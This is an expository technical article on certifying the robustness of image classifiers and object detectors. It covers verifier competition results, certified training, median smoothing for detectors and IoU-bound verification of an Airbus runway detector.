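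Some verifiers that are sound in theory gave wrong answers. The α,β-CROWN team designed one benchmark of 50 queries, each with a counterexample hidden from ordinary attacks. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported proofs for 12 of the queries, and CORA did so for 18. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 queries. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 queries had both a reported proof and a counterexample. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain some of these conflicts.

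A verifier normally handles one ball at a time, so testing a classifier on hundreds of images takes hundreds of proofs. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen sped this up by grouping images that activate similar ReLUs and verifying each group together from an intermediate layer onwards. On networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, this cut the average time for a set of images from 13 hours to 5. The proofs still cover only the chosen images. The two closest images in the MNIST test set differ by 0.33 in ℓ∞ distance, so a ball with ε = 0.1 around one test image contains none of the others.

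### Training for provability

Certified training makes the verifier's job easier by changing the network. Gowal and colleagues compute intervals for all the scores during training and assemble a pessimistic list $\hat z$, with the lowest possible score for the true class and the highest possible score for every other class. They then minimise

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z,y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z,y)$$

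where ℓ is the usual classification loss. Unlike the loss in adversarial training, the pessimistic loss is never lower than the true worst case. Training begins with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, and gradually moves to κ = 0.5 and the full ε. Without this gradual change, training was unstable.

Intervals are very loose for ordinary networks, but training changed these networks until the intervals were fairly tight. The table gives the verified error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which the method can't prove that the label stays the same.

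| Dataset and ε (ℓ∞) | Best earlier method | Interval training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |

On ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the verified error was 93.87% for changes of up to one grey level (ε = 1/255), so the classifier was proven correct on about 6% of the test images. A classifier that always gave the same label would be provably correct on 0.1% of the test images.

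Networks trained in this way are usually less accurate on clean images, because reducing the pessimistic loss makes them fit the data less closely. The competition's two transformers classify only 60% and 62% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, while good ordinary networks exceed 95%. The transformers' designers trained them mainly against PGD and kept them small enough for verifiers to handle, and both choices probably reduced accuracy.

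Some loss is unavoidable where balls that require different answers overlap, as with the half-transparent pedestrian. But the MNIST test images are all more than 0.2 apart, so their balls don't overlap at ε = 0.1. Any loss there would come from the proof method, because interval training also penalizes robust networks with wide intervals.

### A certificate from a single run

Lipschitz networks, the kind LipSSD is based on, avoid the search over cases. If the margin has a Lipschitz constant of K in the ℓ2 distance, a margin of m at the original image proves that the label cannot change for any ε below m/K. In a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the difference between two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2, so a margin of 1.5 is enough for any ε up to about 1.06. Checking an image takes one run of the network and one division.

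It is difficult to train accurate networks with a small Lipschitz constant. Most earlier Lipschitz classifiers had at most 32 million parameters, and enlarging them soon stopped helping. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. They build the network from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so the bound of 1 for each layer is tight. They update these matrices directly with an approximate formula and correct the accumulated error once per epoch, which is faster than converting ordinary matrices into orthogonal ones at every training step.

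LipNeXt also replaces convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image or flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting some of its features sideways, up or down.

On ImageNet at ε = 1, LipNeXt raised the share of images with a correct and certified label by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz models. An ε of 1 is small for such images, since adding one grey level to every value of a 224 × 224 colour photograph moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.5. Randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the image, also works for large networks, but its guarantee is probabilistic.

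### Differences between training seeds

Certified robustness can depend heavily on the random seed used in training, which determines such things as the network's initial weights. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small ResNets on MNIST, changing only the seed. They stopped training each network once its accuracy reached 99.4%, then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images with a five-minute limit per image.

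At ε = 0.007, the verifier proved that the label could not change for an average of 54.3% of the images. This percentage had a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks, while their accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. Networks with nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in the share of images for which a verifier can prove the label won't change.

Le and Cao also surveyed eleven papers that report improvements in certified robustness. The largest gains, including LipNeXt's 8 points, ranged from about 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The ten networks had ordinary training, and networks trained for certification may vary less, which weakens the comparison. It still shows that a gain of a few points from one training run is weak evidence that a method is better.

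A second experiment used images of the surface of Mars, which the networks sorted by whether they showed frost. For most values of ε, the standard deviation was between 5 and 6 points, not much more than the up to 5 points that chance would produce if each of 100 images passed or failed independently. Networks that did well on one half of the images often did no better than other networks on the other half, and the correlation between halves was as low as 0.31. On MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.97, so the differences between networks there were real.

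Each certificate still holds for the one trained network and one image it covers. Retraining a detector or classifier, even on the same data, produces a new network to which the old proofs do not apply, and the share of images that can be certified may be very different.

### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores on different machines.

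If the proved margin is tiny, rounding can make it negative when the network runs. The verifier also rounds its own calculations, and unless it rounds every limit in the safe direction, the claim it reports as proved may be false even in exact arithmetic. The designers of PyRAT, another verifier in the competition, say that it accounts for this. Le and Cao cite 2021 work by Jia and Rinard, who exploited rounding to find counterexamples to proved claims, and a 2025 benchmark by Manino and co-authors, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

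The 2025 competition had the same problem with counterexamples, some of which changed the label on one machine but not on another. Its organisers published two rankings, one that accepted only exact violations and one that allowed an error of 10⁻⁶. But allowing an error can make a true requirement count as false, because an image just outside the forbidden region then qualifies as a violation.

The rules changed in the next edition, which α,β-CROWN also won. A counterexample now has to lie exactly within the perturbation set, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). If the output violates the requirement exactly, the counterexample can overturn another tool's proof. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that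 found the counterexample still gets its points, but the other tool's proof stands. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the fixed software also rounds. A user who needs a guarantee for a particular machine would have to prove a margin larger than that machine's worst rounding error.

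## Median smoothing: a certificate for a modified detector

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN work through a network layer by layer, which is hard for a large detector that ends in NMS. Randomized smoothing needs no access to the layers, but it changes the predictor. The smoothed version of a classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. Jeremy Cohen and co-authors proved a bound for this procedure in 2019. Suppose the original classifier gives a certain label to a noisy copy of x with probability p. For any image within an ℓ2 distance of ε from x, that probability is at least

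$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \varepsilon/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. With p = 0.9 and ε = σ, the bound is 0.61, so the label keeps its majority and the smoothed classifier's answer can't change. The bound holds for every classifier. The noisy copies of two nearby images come from overlapping distributions, and moving from one to the other can change the probability of any outcome only so much.

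In *Detection as Regression* (2020), Chiang, Kumar and colleagues extended the method to detectors and produced what they believe is the first certified defence for them. A majority vote doesn't work for box coordinates, because a detector rarely outputs exactly the same number for two noisy copies of an image.

### Why the median and not the mean

Averaging each coordinate over the noisy copies is the obvious replacement for a vote, but Chiang and colleagues' bound for averages depends only on the average and the range of possible values. Suppose the left edge of a box can lie anywhere from 0 to 640 pixels and averages 320. At ε/σ = 1.44, the ratio in their main experiments, the bound guarantees only that the average stays between 48 and 592 on altered images, even if every noisy copy of the original image put the edge at exactly 320.

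Averages can also produce boxes that the detector never predicted. If the detector places an edge at 100 in half the noisy copies and at 300 in the other half, the average is 200. The median is always a value that the detector predicted for some noisy copy, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. The method takes the median of each coordinate separately, so the four coordinates of a smoothed box can still come from different copies.

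To bound the median, Chiang and colleagues turn the coordinate into a yes-or-no question, to which the classifier bound applies. Let $h_p(x)$ be the value that a fraction p of the noisy copies of x stay at or below, so $h_{0.5}$ is the median. Define

$$\underline p = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \varepsilon/\sigma\big), \qquad \overline p = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \varepsilon/\sigma\big)$$

and let Λ be $h_{\overline p}(x)$. On noisy copies of x, the coordinate is at most Λ with probability at least $\overline p$. Now take an altered image x + δ within distance ε. By the classifier bound, the coordinate is at most Λ on its noisy copies with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\overline p) - \varepsilon/\sigma)$, which equals p. The p-th percentile on the altered image therefore can't exceed Λ. The same argument in the other direction gives a lower limit, so

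$$h_{\underline p}(x) \;\le\; h_p(x+\delta) \;\le\; h_{\overline p}(x)$$

Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so ε/σ = 1.44. For the median, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, and the two limits are Φ(−1.44) = 0.075 and Φ(1.44) = 0.925. After any change to the image within the bound, the median lies between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the values on the original image. If those percentiles are 203 and 208 pixels, no such change can move the smoothed edge outside that range.

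The method cannot compute these percentiles exactly, so it estimates them from 2,000 noisy copies. It sorts the resulting values and picks two that enclose the true percentiles, each with 99.999% confidence. By the binomial formula, these are roughly the 100th and 1,900th values, or about the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sample. A box has five numbers with two limits each, so the chance that any of the ten limits is wrong is at most 0.01%. The guarantee applies to the exact median over all possible noise, whereas the detector in use approximates that median from a finite sample.

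### From a list of boxes to a fixed set of numbers

Taking a median requires a value of the same quantity from every noisy copy of the image, but a detector's list of detections varies in length and order. If the detector misses the first of five cars in one copy, the second car moves into first place in that list, and the coordinates at every position describe the wrong object.

Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by score or centre position and pad the end of the list with ∞. They also divide the boxes into bins by class, by cell of a 3 × 3 grid over the image, or by both. Each bin has its own list, so when boxes are binned by class, a dog detected in only some noisy copies doesn't shift the cars' positions in their list. A drawback of grid cells is that a box centred near a grid line can fall into different cells in different copies.

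The value ∞ also handles objects that disappear. If fewer than half of the noisy copies have a box in a given place, the median there is ∞ and the smoothed detector outputs nothing. If more than about 5% of copies lack the box, the upper limit is ∞, and the certificate can't rule out that a change within the bound removes the box. The class counts as a fifth coordinate, and the certificate requires its upper and lower limits to be identical.

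These steps come after the original detector's score cut-off and NMS. The method treats the whole detector as a black box, so the jumps that NMS introduces need no separate analysis. They matter only if they make the detector's outputs differ across the noisy copies.

Detectors trained on clean photographs do badly on the noisy copies, because the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, which is three times that of the mildest Gaussian noise in the corruption benchmarks. Chiang and colleagues therefore run a denoiser, a network that removes most of the noise, on each copy before detection, so the detector doesn't need retraining. The bound still applies because it holds for any function of the noisy image, including a denoiser followed by a detector. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that smoothed classifiers also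 do badly when their base model can't handle noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses diffusion models, a kind of image generator, as denoisers.

### Certified precision and recall

The certificate gives a lower and an upper limit for each edge of a box. A detection is certifiably correct if every box within these limits has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. The smallest IoU always occurs at one of the 16 combinations of limits, unless the edges could cross, in which case it is zero. If a 100 × 100 box starts exactly on its object, the detection is certifiably correct with limits up to 14 pixels from each edge. At 15 pixels, the box could shrink to 70 × 70, with an IoU of 0.49. This is correctness under perturbation because the comparison is with the true object, but the same limits could also support a claim of bounded invariance.

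Certified recall is the number of certifiably correct detections divided by the number of true objects. Certified precision is the number of certifiably correct detections divided by the most detections the smoothed detector could output on any altered image. That maximum includes places in the list that are empty on the original image but could be filled after a change. A false box in 6% of the noisy copies can therefore lower certified precision even though the smoothed detector never outputs it on the original image.

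Chiang and colleagues computed both quantities at five score cut-offs between 0.1 and 0.8 and combined them into a certified average precision (AP), a lower limit on the AP under any attack within the bound.

### Results on COCO

The main tests ran YOLOv3 on all 5,000 COCO test images, with ε = 0.36. The original detector has an AP of 48.66% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The table shows how much the conversion and the denoiser affect the smoothed detector.

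| Bins | Sorted by | Denoiser | AP, clean images | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Score | Yes | 17.60% | 1.24% |
| None | Location | Yes | 21.51% | 1.24% |
| Grid cell | Location | Yes | 28.90% | 2.67% |
| Class | Location | Yes | 29.75% | 3.32% |
| Grid cell and class | Location | Yes | 32.04% | 4.18% |
| Grid cell and class | Location | No | 9.49% | 0.44% |

Even the best version loses about a third of the original AP on clean images. Xiang and Mittal, whose patch defence loses far less accuracy, also criticise this loss.

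A certified AP of 4.18% makes the result look slightly worse than it is, because AP combines precision and recall, and both are low here. At a score cut-off of 0.8, the smoothed detector found 20.87% of the objects on clean images and had certificates for 11.44%, so more than half of the objects it found were certifiably correct. Certified precision was 29.73%, compared with an ordinary precision of 91.93%. Part of this drop comes from the allowance for extra boxes. From these figures, the largest possible number of detections works out to about 1.7 times the number on clean images.

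More accurate detectors did not give better certificates.

| Detector | Original AP | Smoothed AP | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Chiang and colleagues found this surprising. They had chosen the sorting and binning by testing them on YOLOv3, so other settings might suit the two-stage detectors better.

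The results for different radii come from a smaller test on the first 500 images, with a cut-off of 0.8. In that test, clean precision was 89.30% and clean recall was 16.07%. The second column gives the percentiles that enclose the median when σ = 0.25.

| ε (ℓ2) | Percentiles | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34th–66th | 63.13% | 13.46% |
| 0.25 | 16th–84th | 41.39% | 10.79% |
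| 0.36 | 7.5th–92.5th | 28.86% | 9.10% |
| 0.50 | 2.3rd–97.7th | 15.82% | 6.78% |

Precision falls faster than recall because the number of boxes that an attack might add grows quickly with ε.

### How much of the gap is real

Chiang and colleagues attacked their best smoothed detector with a version of DAG adapted to the smoothing. The attack took 20 gradient steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies of the image. Recall fell by only 1.1%, far less than the certificates allow, so they concluded that their bound is probably quite loose.

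The bound is probably loose. The classifier bound assumes the worst possible function, and a real detector is unlikely to behave that way for every coordinate. The smallest-IoU calculation also assumes that all four edges reach their worst positions together, which may be impossible with a single altered image. But the attack may also have been weak. Five noisy copies give only a rough gradient for a median over 2,000, and a better search might do more damage. The true robustness of the smoothed detector lies between the two figures.

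None of this protects the original YOLOv3. The certificate covers a new detector that consists of the denoiser, YOLOv3 and the median over noisy copies, and a user who deploys YOLOv3 alone gets no guarantee. (Sampling can also support a probabilistic claim about an unmodified detector, but that is a different kind of guarantee.)

The new detector is also slow because it runs the original detector 2,000 times for every image, in ordinary use as well as in testing. If the original handles 30 images a second, the new one takes over a minute per image. Lébé and colleagues see this as an obstacle where detections are needed quickly. Yet 2,000 noisy copies is a small sample compared with the tens or hundreds of thousands that certificates for classifiers typically take, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025).

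### The radius in grey levels

An ℓ2 radius of 0.36 is tiny for a photograph. Chiang and colleagues don't give the resolution of their input images, but at 640 × 640 with three colours, spreading the change evenly over all 1,228,800 values gives

$$\frac{0.36}{\sqrt{1{,}228{,}800}} \times 255 \approx 0.08 \text{ grey levels per value}$$

Spread evenly over a 416 × 416 image, a change at the certified radius alters each value by 0.13 of a level. Values in an 8-bit image can only change by whole levels, so at 640 × 640 an attacker could alter about 8,400 values, or 0.7% of them, by one level each. Shifting every value in the 640 × 640 image by one level is invisible, but it moves the image a distance of 4.3, twelve times the certified radius.

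More noise can't easily close this gap. Certifying the one-level shift at the same ratio of 1.44 would require σ = 3, three times the full range from black to white, and no denoiser could recover the scene at that noise level. Keeping σ at 0.25 would raise the ratio to about 17, making the percentiles too extreme to estimate with any practical number of samples. The certified ℓ2 radius depends on σ and not on the number of pixels, so the guarantee per pixel shrinks as images get larger.

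### Later smoothing methods

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) bounds the change in the whole output instead of each coordinate. The method needs a distance between outputs that obeys the triangle inequality, such as 1 − IoU for two boxes. It runs the original predictor on noisy copies of the image and chooses the output with the smallest median distance to the others. It then finds a radius R around that output, large enough that a majority of the outputs would stay within R on any altered image. At ε/σ = 1.44, R must contain a little over 92.5% of the outputs from the unaltered image's noisy copies.

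The smoothed output on an altered image lies close to half of the outputs for that image. More than half of those outputs also lie within R of the original smoothed output, so the two groups share at least one output. By the triangle inequality, the original and new smoothed outputs are then at most 3R apart. To guarantee an IoU of at least 0.5, R can be at most 1/6, so nearly all noisy copies must give boxes that have an IoU of at least 0.83 with the central box. This is bounded invariance, because the new output is compared with the smoothed predictor's own output on the original image. In the reported experiments, the certificates hold with 99% probability.

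Other papers apply median smoothing to different tasks. *COMMIT* (2024) uses it in systems that combine several sensors to predict a three-dimensional box around the vehicle ahead. It bounds each of the seven numbers that describe the box, including its rotation, and derives a lower limit on the IoU with the true box. *FS-IQA* (2025), which scores image quality, adds the noise to the features that a network computes from an image, not to the image itself, so only the last stage has to run on every noisy copy. The basic guarantee covers changes to the features, so a guarantee about pixels also requires a bound on how far changes to the pixels can move the features.

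Two papers from 2026 revisit the choice between mean and median. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that discards a fraction α of the values at each end and averages the rest. With α = 0 this is the mean, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median. If a predictor expects another car either to turn at once or to wait, a trimmed average can still fall between the two. Figueiredo and colleagues therefore group similar predictions, smooth each group separately and choose a group with probability proportional to its size. On data from a driving simulator, the resulting predictions were on average 27% closer to the true distribution of paths than those from trimming alone. In a quadrotor test, the method cut collisions by 90% compared with the best earlier smoothing method. Grouping might also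 help to match boxes across noisy copies. For that step, Chiang and colleagues suggested learning a better conversion than sorting and binning.

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, show that the mean can give useful certificates after all if the bound takes into account how much the values vary. If the output has variance C over the noisy copies and may change by at most t, the certified radius is

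$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\ln\left(1 + t^2/C\right)}$$

For an edge with a standard deviation of 2 pixels and a tolerance of 10, this gives R = 1.8σ, regardless of the image's width. Zhang and Frank tighten the bound further with the gradient of the smoothed output. If the edge moves in proportion to the noise, the gradient accounts for all the variance and the radius rises to 5σ. The median bound also gives 5σ in this case, but it requires estimating a percentile that only about one in 3.5 million noisy copies exceeds.

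The gradient version gave significantly larger radii than trimming in predicting the angle of a rotated MNIST digit. That task always outputs a single number, but a detector can lose a box in some noisy copies. The median tolerates ∞ as a placeholder for a missing box, but the mean would become infinite, so the method would need another way to represent missing boxes.

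## A runway detector at Airbus: proving the worst-case box overlap

Median smoothing replaces a detector with a new one that needs 2,000 runs per image, which is too slow for an aircraft on final approach. In *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, left the network unchanged and computed a lower bound on the overlap between its predicted box and the runway across a whole perturbation set. The method is called IBP IoU in their preprint and VerifIoU in a later version for a 2025 avionics conference.

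### Finding the runway

Airliners can already land automatically, but the equipment is expensive and reduces the number of landings an airport can handle per hour, so crews use it only in bad weather. In good visibility, the pilot still has to see the runway. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (*LARD*, 2023) suggest that cameras could help with these landings, particularly if airlines one day fly with a single pilot.

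Researchers found no public collection of runway images taken from the front of an aircraft, so they built one, called LARD. It covers a "landing approach cone", a set of positions and orientations typical of an airliner on approach. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the aiming point on the runway and up to 4 degrees to either side, with a descent angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees. It also sets ranges for the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw.

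The training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways, made with Google Earth Studio at 2448 × 2648 pixels. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways and about a hundred hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. Each label gives the four corners of the runway. The main task assumes clear daylight, a fully visible runway and only one runway that the aircraft could be approaching, so it excludes haze, rain and parallel runways. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents the dataset's successor, notes that studies of camera-based landing rarely describe such operating conditions in detail.

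In a landing system designed by the company Daedalean, a detector first finds the runway in a large image, and a second network locates the runway's corners in a crop around the detected box. The system then uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation from the corners. A badly placed box can therefore cause an error in the estimated position.

### The stability property

Cohen and colleagues consider an image with one runway and take the box with the highest objectness score. If b(x′) is this box on the altered image x′, Ω the perturbation set and G the true box, they require

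$$\min_{x'\in\Omega} \text{IoU}\big(b(x'),G\big) \ge t$$

They call this stability, and it is correctness under perturbation for a single box. They assume the perturbation does not move the runway, so G stays the same for every x′.

The definition allows many candidate boxes, but a proof for one candidate is enough only if that candidate keeps the highest score throughout the perturbation set. The tested networks avoid this problem by outputting only four numbers, the coordinates of one box. They output no objectness score or class, and they don't use NMS. Such a network can misplace the runway, and it outputs a box even when the image contains no runway.

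The proof has two steps. First, an existing verifier computes an interval for each of the four coordinates, containing every value that the coordinate takes over the perturbation set. Then the new method finds the lowest IoU that any box with coordinates in these intervals can have. If this lowest IoU is at least t, the detector is stable on that image.

### From coordinates to overlap

Suppose the true box has opposite corners at (0, 0) and (10, 10). The detector predicts this box exactly on the original image, and the first step shows that each predicted coordinate can move by at most 1. The left and bottom edges then lie between −1 and 1, and the right and top edges between 9 and 11.

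The simplest way to bound the IoU is to apply interval arithmetic to each part of its formula. The predicted box is between 8 and 12 wide and equally high, so its area lies between 64 and 144. The part inside the true box is between 8 and 10 wide and equally high, so the intersection lies between 64 and 100. The union is the sum of the two boxes' areas minus the intersection, which makes it at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180. The resulting lower bound is

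$$\text{IoU} \ge \frac{64}{180} \approx 0.36$$

No allowed box has an IoU this low. The intersection is 64 only if the predicted box has shrunk to 8 × 8, and the predicted box's area is 144 only if it has grown to 12 × 12. Interval arithmetic combines these two values because it bounds the area and the intersection separately. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 100/64, or 1.56, although an IoU cannot exceed 1.

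(The preprint prints this formula with a mistake: it adds the intersection in the denominator instead of subtracting it. The printed lower bound could never exceed one third, even for a perfect box that cannot move. The experiments report many boxes certified at t = 0.5 with plain intervals, so they must have used a different formula.)

The exact method relies on how IoU changes as each edge moves. When a left edge starts outside the true box and moves right, it first removes only area outside the true box, so the union shrinks, the intersection stays the same and the IoU rises. Once it passes the true edge, the intersection shrinks by a larger proportion than the union, and the IoU falls. So whatever the other three coordinates are, the IoU is highest when a coordinate matches its true value, and moving it further away in either direction can only lower the IoU.

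The minimum over an interval is therefore at one of its ends. With four coordinates, this leaves 2⁴ = 16 boxes to check, as Chiang's group did for their smoothed detector. In the example, the IoU is 100/144 = 0.69 for the largest box, 81/119 = 0.68 for a box shifted diagonally by 1, and 64/100 = 0.64 for the smallest box. The other combinations lie between 0.66 and 0.70, so the minimum is 0.64. This proves stability at t = 0.5, while the interval bound of 0.36 is too low to prove it.

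The highest possible IoU is just as easy to find, by moving each coordinate as close to its true value as its interval allows. If even that IoU is below t, the detector fails on every image in the perturbation set.

Cohen and colleagues prove that their bound is optimal, meaning that no sound method can give a tighter one from the same four intervals. But the intervals can include boxes that the network never outputs. If a perturbation moves the whole 10 × 10 box sideways by up to 3 without changing its size, the lowest IoU is 70/130 = 0.54. The intervals for the left and right edges also allow both edges to move inwards by 3, which gives an IoU of 40/100 = 0.40. The detector is therefore stable at t = 0.5, but the optimal bound is too low to prove it.

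### Forty images of Reykjavík

Cohen and colleagues tested two small convolutional networks. One locates a handwritten MNIST digit, 28 pixels wide, on a black background of 90 × 90 pixels. The other locates runways in LARD images reduced to 256 × 256 pixels. The runway network's layer sizes imply about 17 million parameters, nearly all in one layer, and about 900,000 ReLUs.

The researchers selected 40 images for each network. The runway images are all synthetic views of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away. The ground-truth boxes range from 70 to 706 pixels. These figures must be areas, because the images are only 256 pixels wide.

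They considered three kinds of change. White noise can change every pixel value independently by up to ε, so its perturbation set is an ℓ∞ ball. Brightness adds the same amount to every value, and contrast multiplies every value by the same factor. (Read literally, their contrast formula would turn the image almost black, so the values in the table are presumably deviations from a factor of 1.)

For the first step, they used the tool auto_LiRPA with interval bound propagation, CROWN, or CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP saves time by using intervals for the inner layers and lines only for the last bound. The table gives the percentage of runway images certified at t = 0.5.

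| Perturbation | Size | CROWN-IBP, exact IoU | CROWN, interval IoU | CROWN, exact IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 97.2 |
| White noise | 0.0006 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 75.0 |
| White noise | 0.0008 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 94.4 |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 86.1 |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 82.5 |
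| Contrast | 0.02 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 58.8 |
| Contrast | 0.03 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 38.1 |

The bounds in both steps have to be tight. With plain interval bound propagation in the first step, the group certified no boxes, however they bounded the IoU. With CROWN, replacing interval arithmetic with the exact IoU bound raised the certified share under white noise of 0.0006 from 2.8% to 75.0%. The exact bound takes longer to compute than interval arithmetic, but little time compared with the first step. On the digits, at a noise level of 0.0004, CROWN certified none with interval arithmetic and about two thirds with the exact bound.

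The noise and brightness results for runways are all multiples of 1/36 (97.2% is 35 images, 75.0% is 27 and 27.8% is 10), so they fit a sample of 36 images, not 40. The detector's box may have been wrong on the other four images before any change, which would have made a proof impossible, but the preprint doesn't explain the difference. The contrast results fit 97 images. The table is good evidence that one method beats another, but it is weak evidence about runway detection in general because the samples are small and come from a single airport.

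CROWN gives one set of bounds without splitting the problem into cases, and the group did not search for violations. The 72.2% of images without a certificate under white noise of 0.0008 could therefore be unstable, or their intervals could be too wide to prove stability.

### How small the changes are

The preprint does not give the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, white noise of 0.0004 to 0.0008 is 0.1 to 0.2 of a grey level, so the original is the only 8-bit image in such a perturbation set.

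Shrinking the image makes these bounds slightly less unrealistic. If the resizing averages neighbouring pixels, each network input combines about 99 values from the full image, so changing ten of those by one level moves the average by 0.1. If the camera adds independent noise with a standard deviation of one level to every pixel, averaging reduces the standard deviation to about 0.1, but the largest change among the 196,608 inputs will typically be between 0.4 and 0.5 of a level. Even this mild noise would usually fall outside the largest perturbation set in the table.

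The brightness bounds are larger, between 1 and 2 grey levels. Raising every value by 0.004 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.004, ten times the noise bound of 0.0004. The certified shares are still almost the same, at 94.4% and 97.2%. The brightness set contains only a line of images, whereas an attacker can choose nearly 200,000 values separately within the noise set. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier* (2024) likewise reports that a network was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast.

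None of these perturbations moves the camera. Simone Rossetti (2026), in the blog post *VerifIoU*, points out that the true box can stay fixed under noise and brightness changes but has to move with the runway under rotation or a change of viewpoint. He suggests representing the runway by a polygon, since a tilted runway fills little of an upright box. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with homographies, which describe how the image of a flat surface changes when the camera moves. Its runway case study uses a classifier, which doesn't predict a box.

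### Adding the second stage

Cohen and colleagues used earlier results for the network that finds the corners. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) had verified a network that Boeing designed to find 16 key points on a runway, including its four corners. The network has 75 layers and about 2 million parameters, and it takes greyscale images of 112 × 112 pixels. It outputs a map for each key point, and the pixel with the highest value gives the point's position.

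Kouvaros and colleagues required all 16 points to stay on the same pixels as in the original image. This is bounded invariance with no tolerance, which is much stricter than requiring an IoU of 0.5. Using a complete verifier with a limit of three hours per query, they proved this invariance for all 20 test images at a noise bound of 10⁻⁸. At 10⁻³ they proved it for none. The verifier found violations for eight images and ran out of time on the other twelve.

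To combine the stages, Cohen and colleagues take the smaller of the two bounds at which every image passed.

| Perturbation | Runway box | Key points | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0002 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |
| Brightness | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The combined noise bound is so small mainly because Kouvaros and colleagues tested no value between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻³. The key-point network's limit could lie anywhere between those two values. As it stands, the bound has hardly any physical meaning, because in 32-bit arithmetic neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a bright pixel cannot change by as little as 10⁻⁸.

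Cohen and colleagues call the combination naive, and it proves less than the table suggests. The two networks come from different companies and were tested on different images. More importantly, the second network in a real system would receive a crop around the first one's box. When noise moves the box, the crop shows a different part of the scene, perhaps at a different scale. A proof that the key points are robust to noise in a fixed image doesn't cover this change, even if the noise is small. A proof for the whole system would have to cover every crop the first stage could produce.

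An IoU of 0.5 also does not ensure that the crop contains what the second stage needs. In the earlier example, the worst box runs from (1, 1) to (9, 9). Its IoU is 0.64, well above the threshold, but it cuts a strip off every side of the true box. If the runway's far edge lies along the top of the true box and its near edge along the bottom, the crop contains none of the runway's four corners.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) therefore requires the predicted box to enclose the whole true box as well as reach the IoU threshold, because the position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. The paper enlarges predicted boxes with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled data to choose a margin large enough for the enlarged box to contain the object with a chosen frequency.

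The coordinate intervals from the first step could also prove enclosure. Suppose the system in the example adds a margin of 1 to every side of the predicted box. The left and bottom edges then lie between −2 and 0, and the right and top edges between 10 and 12, so the box always contains the whole runway. The worst case is now the largest box, with an IoU of 100/196 = 0.51. Both conditions hold at t = 0.5, but at t = 0.6 the margin would make the proof fail.

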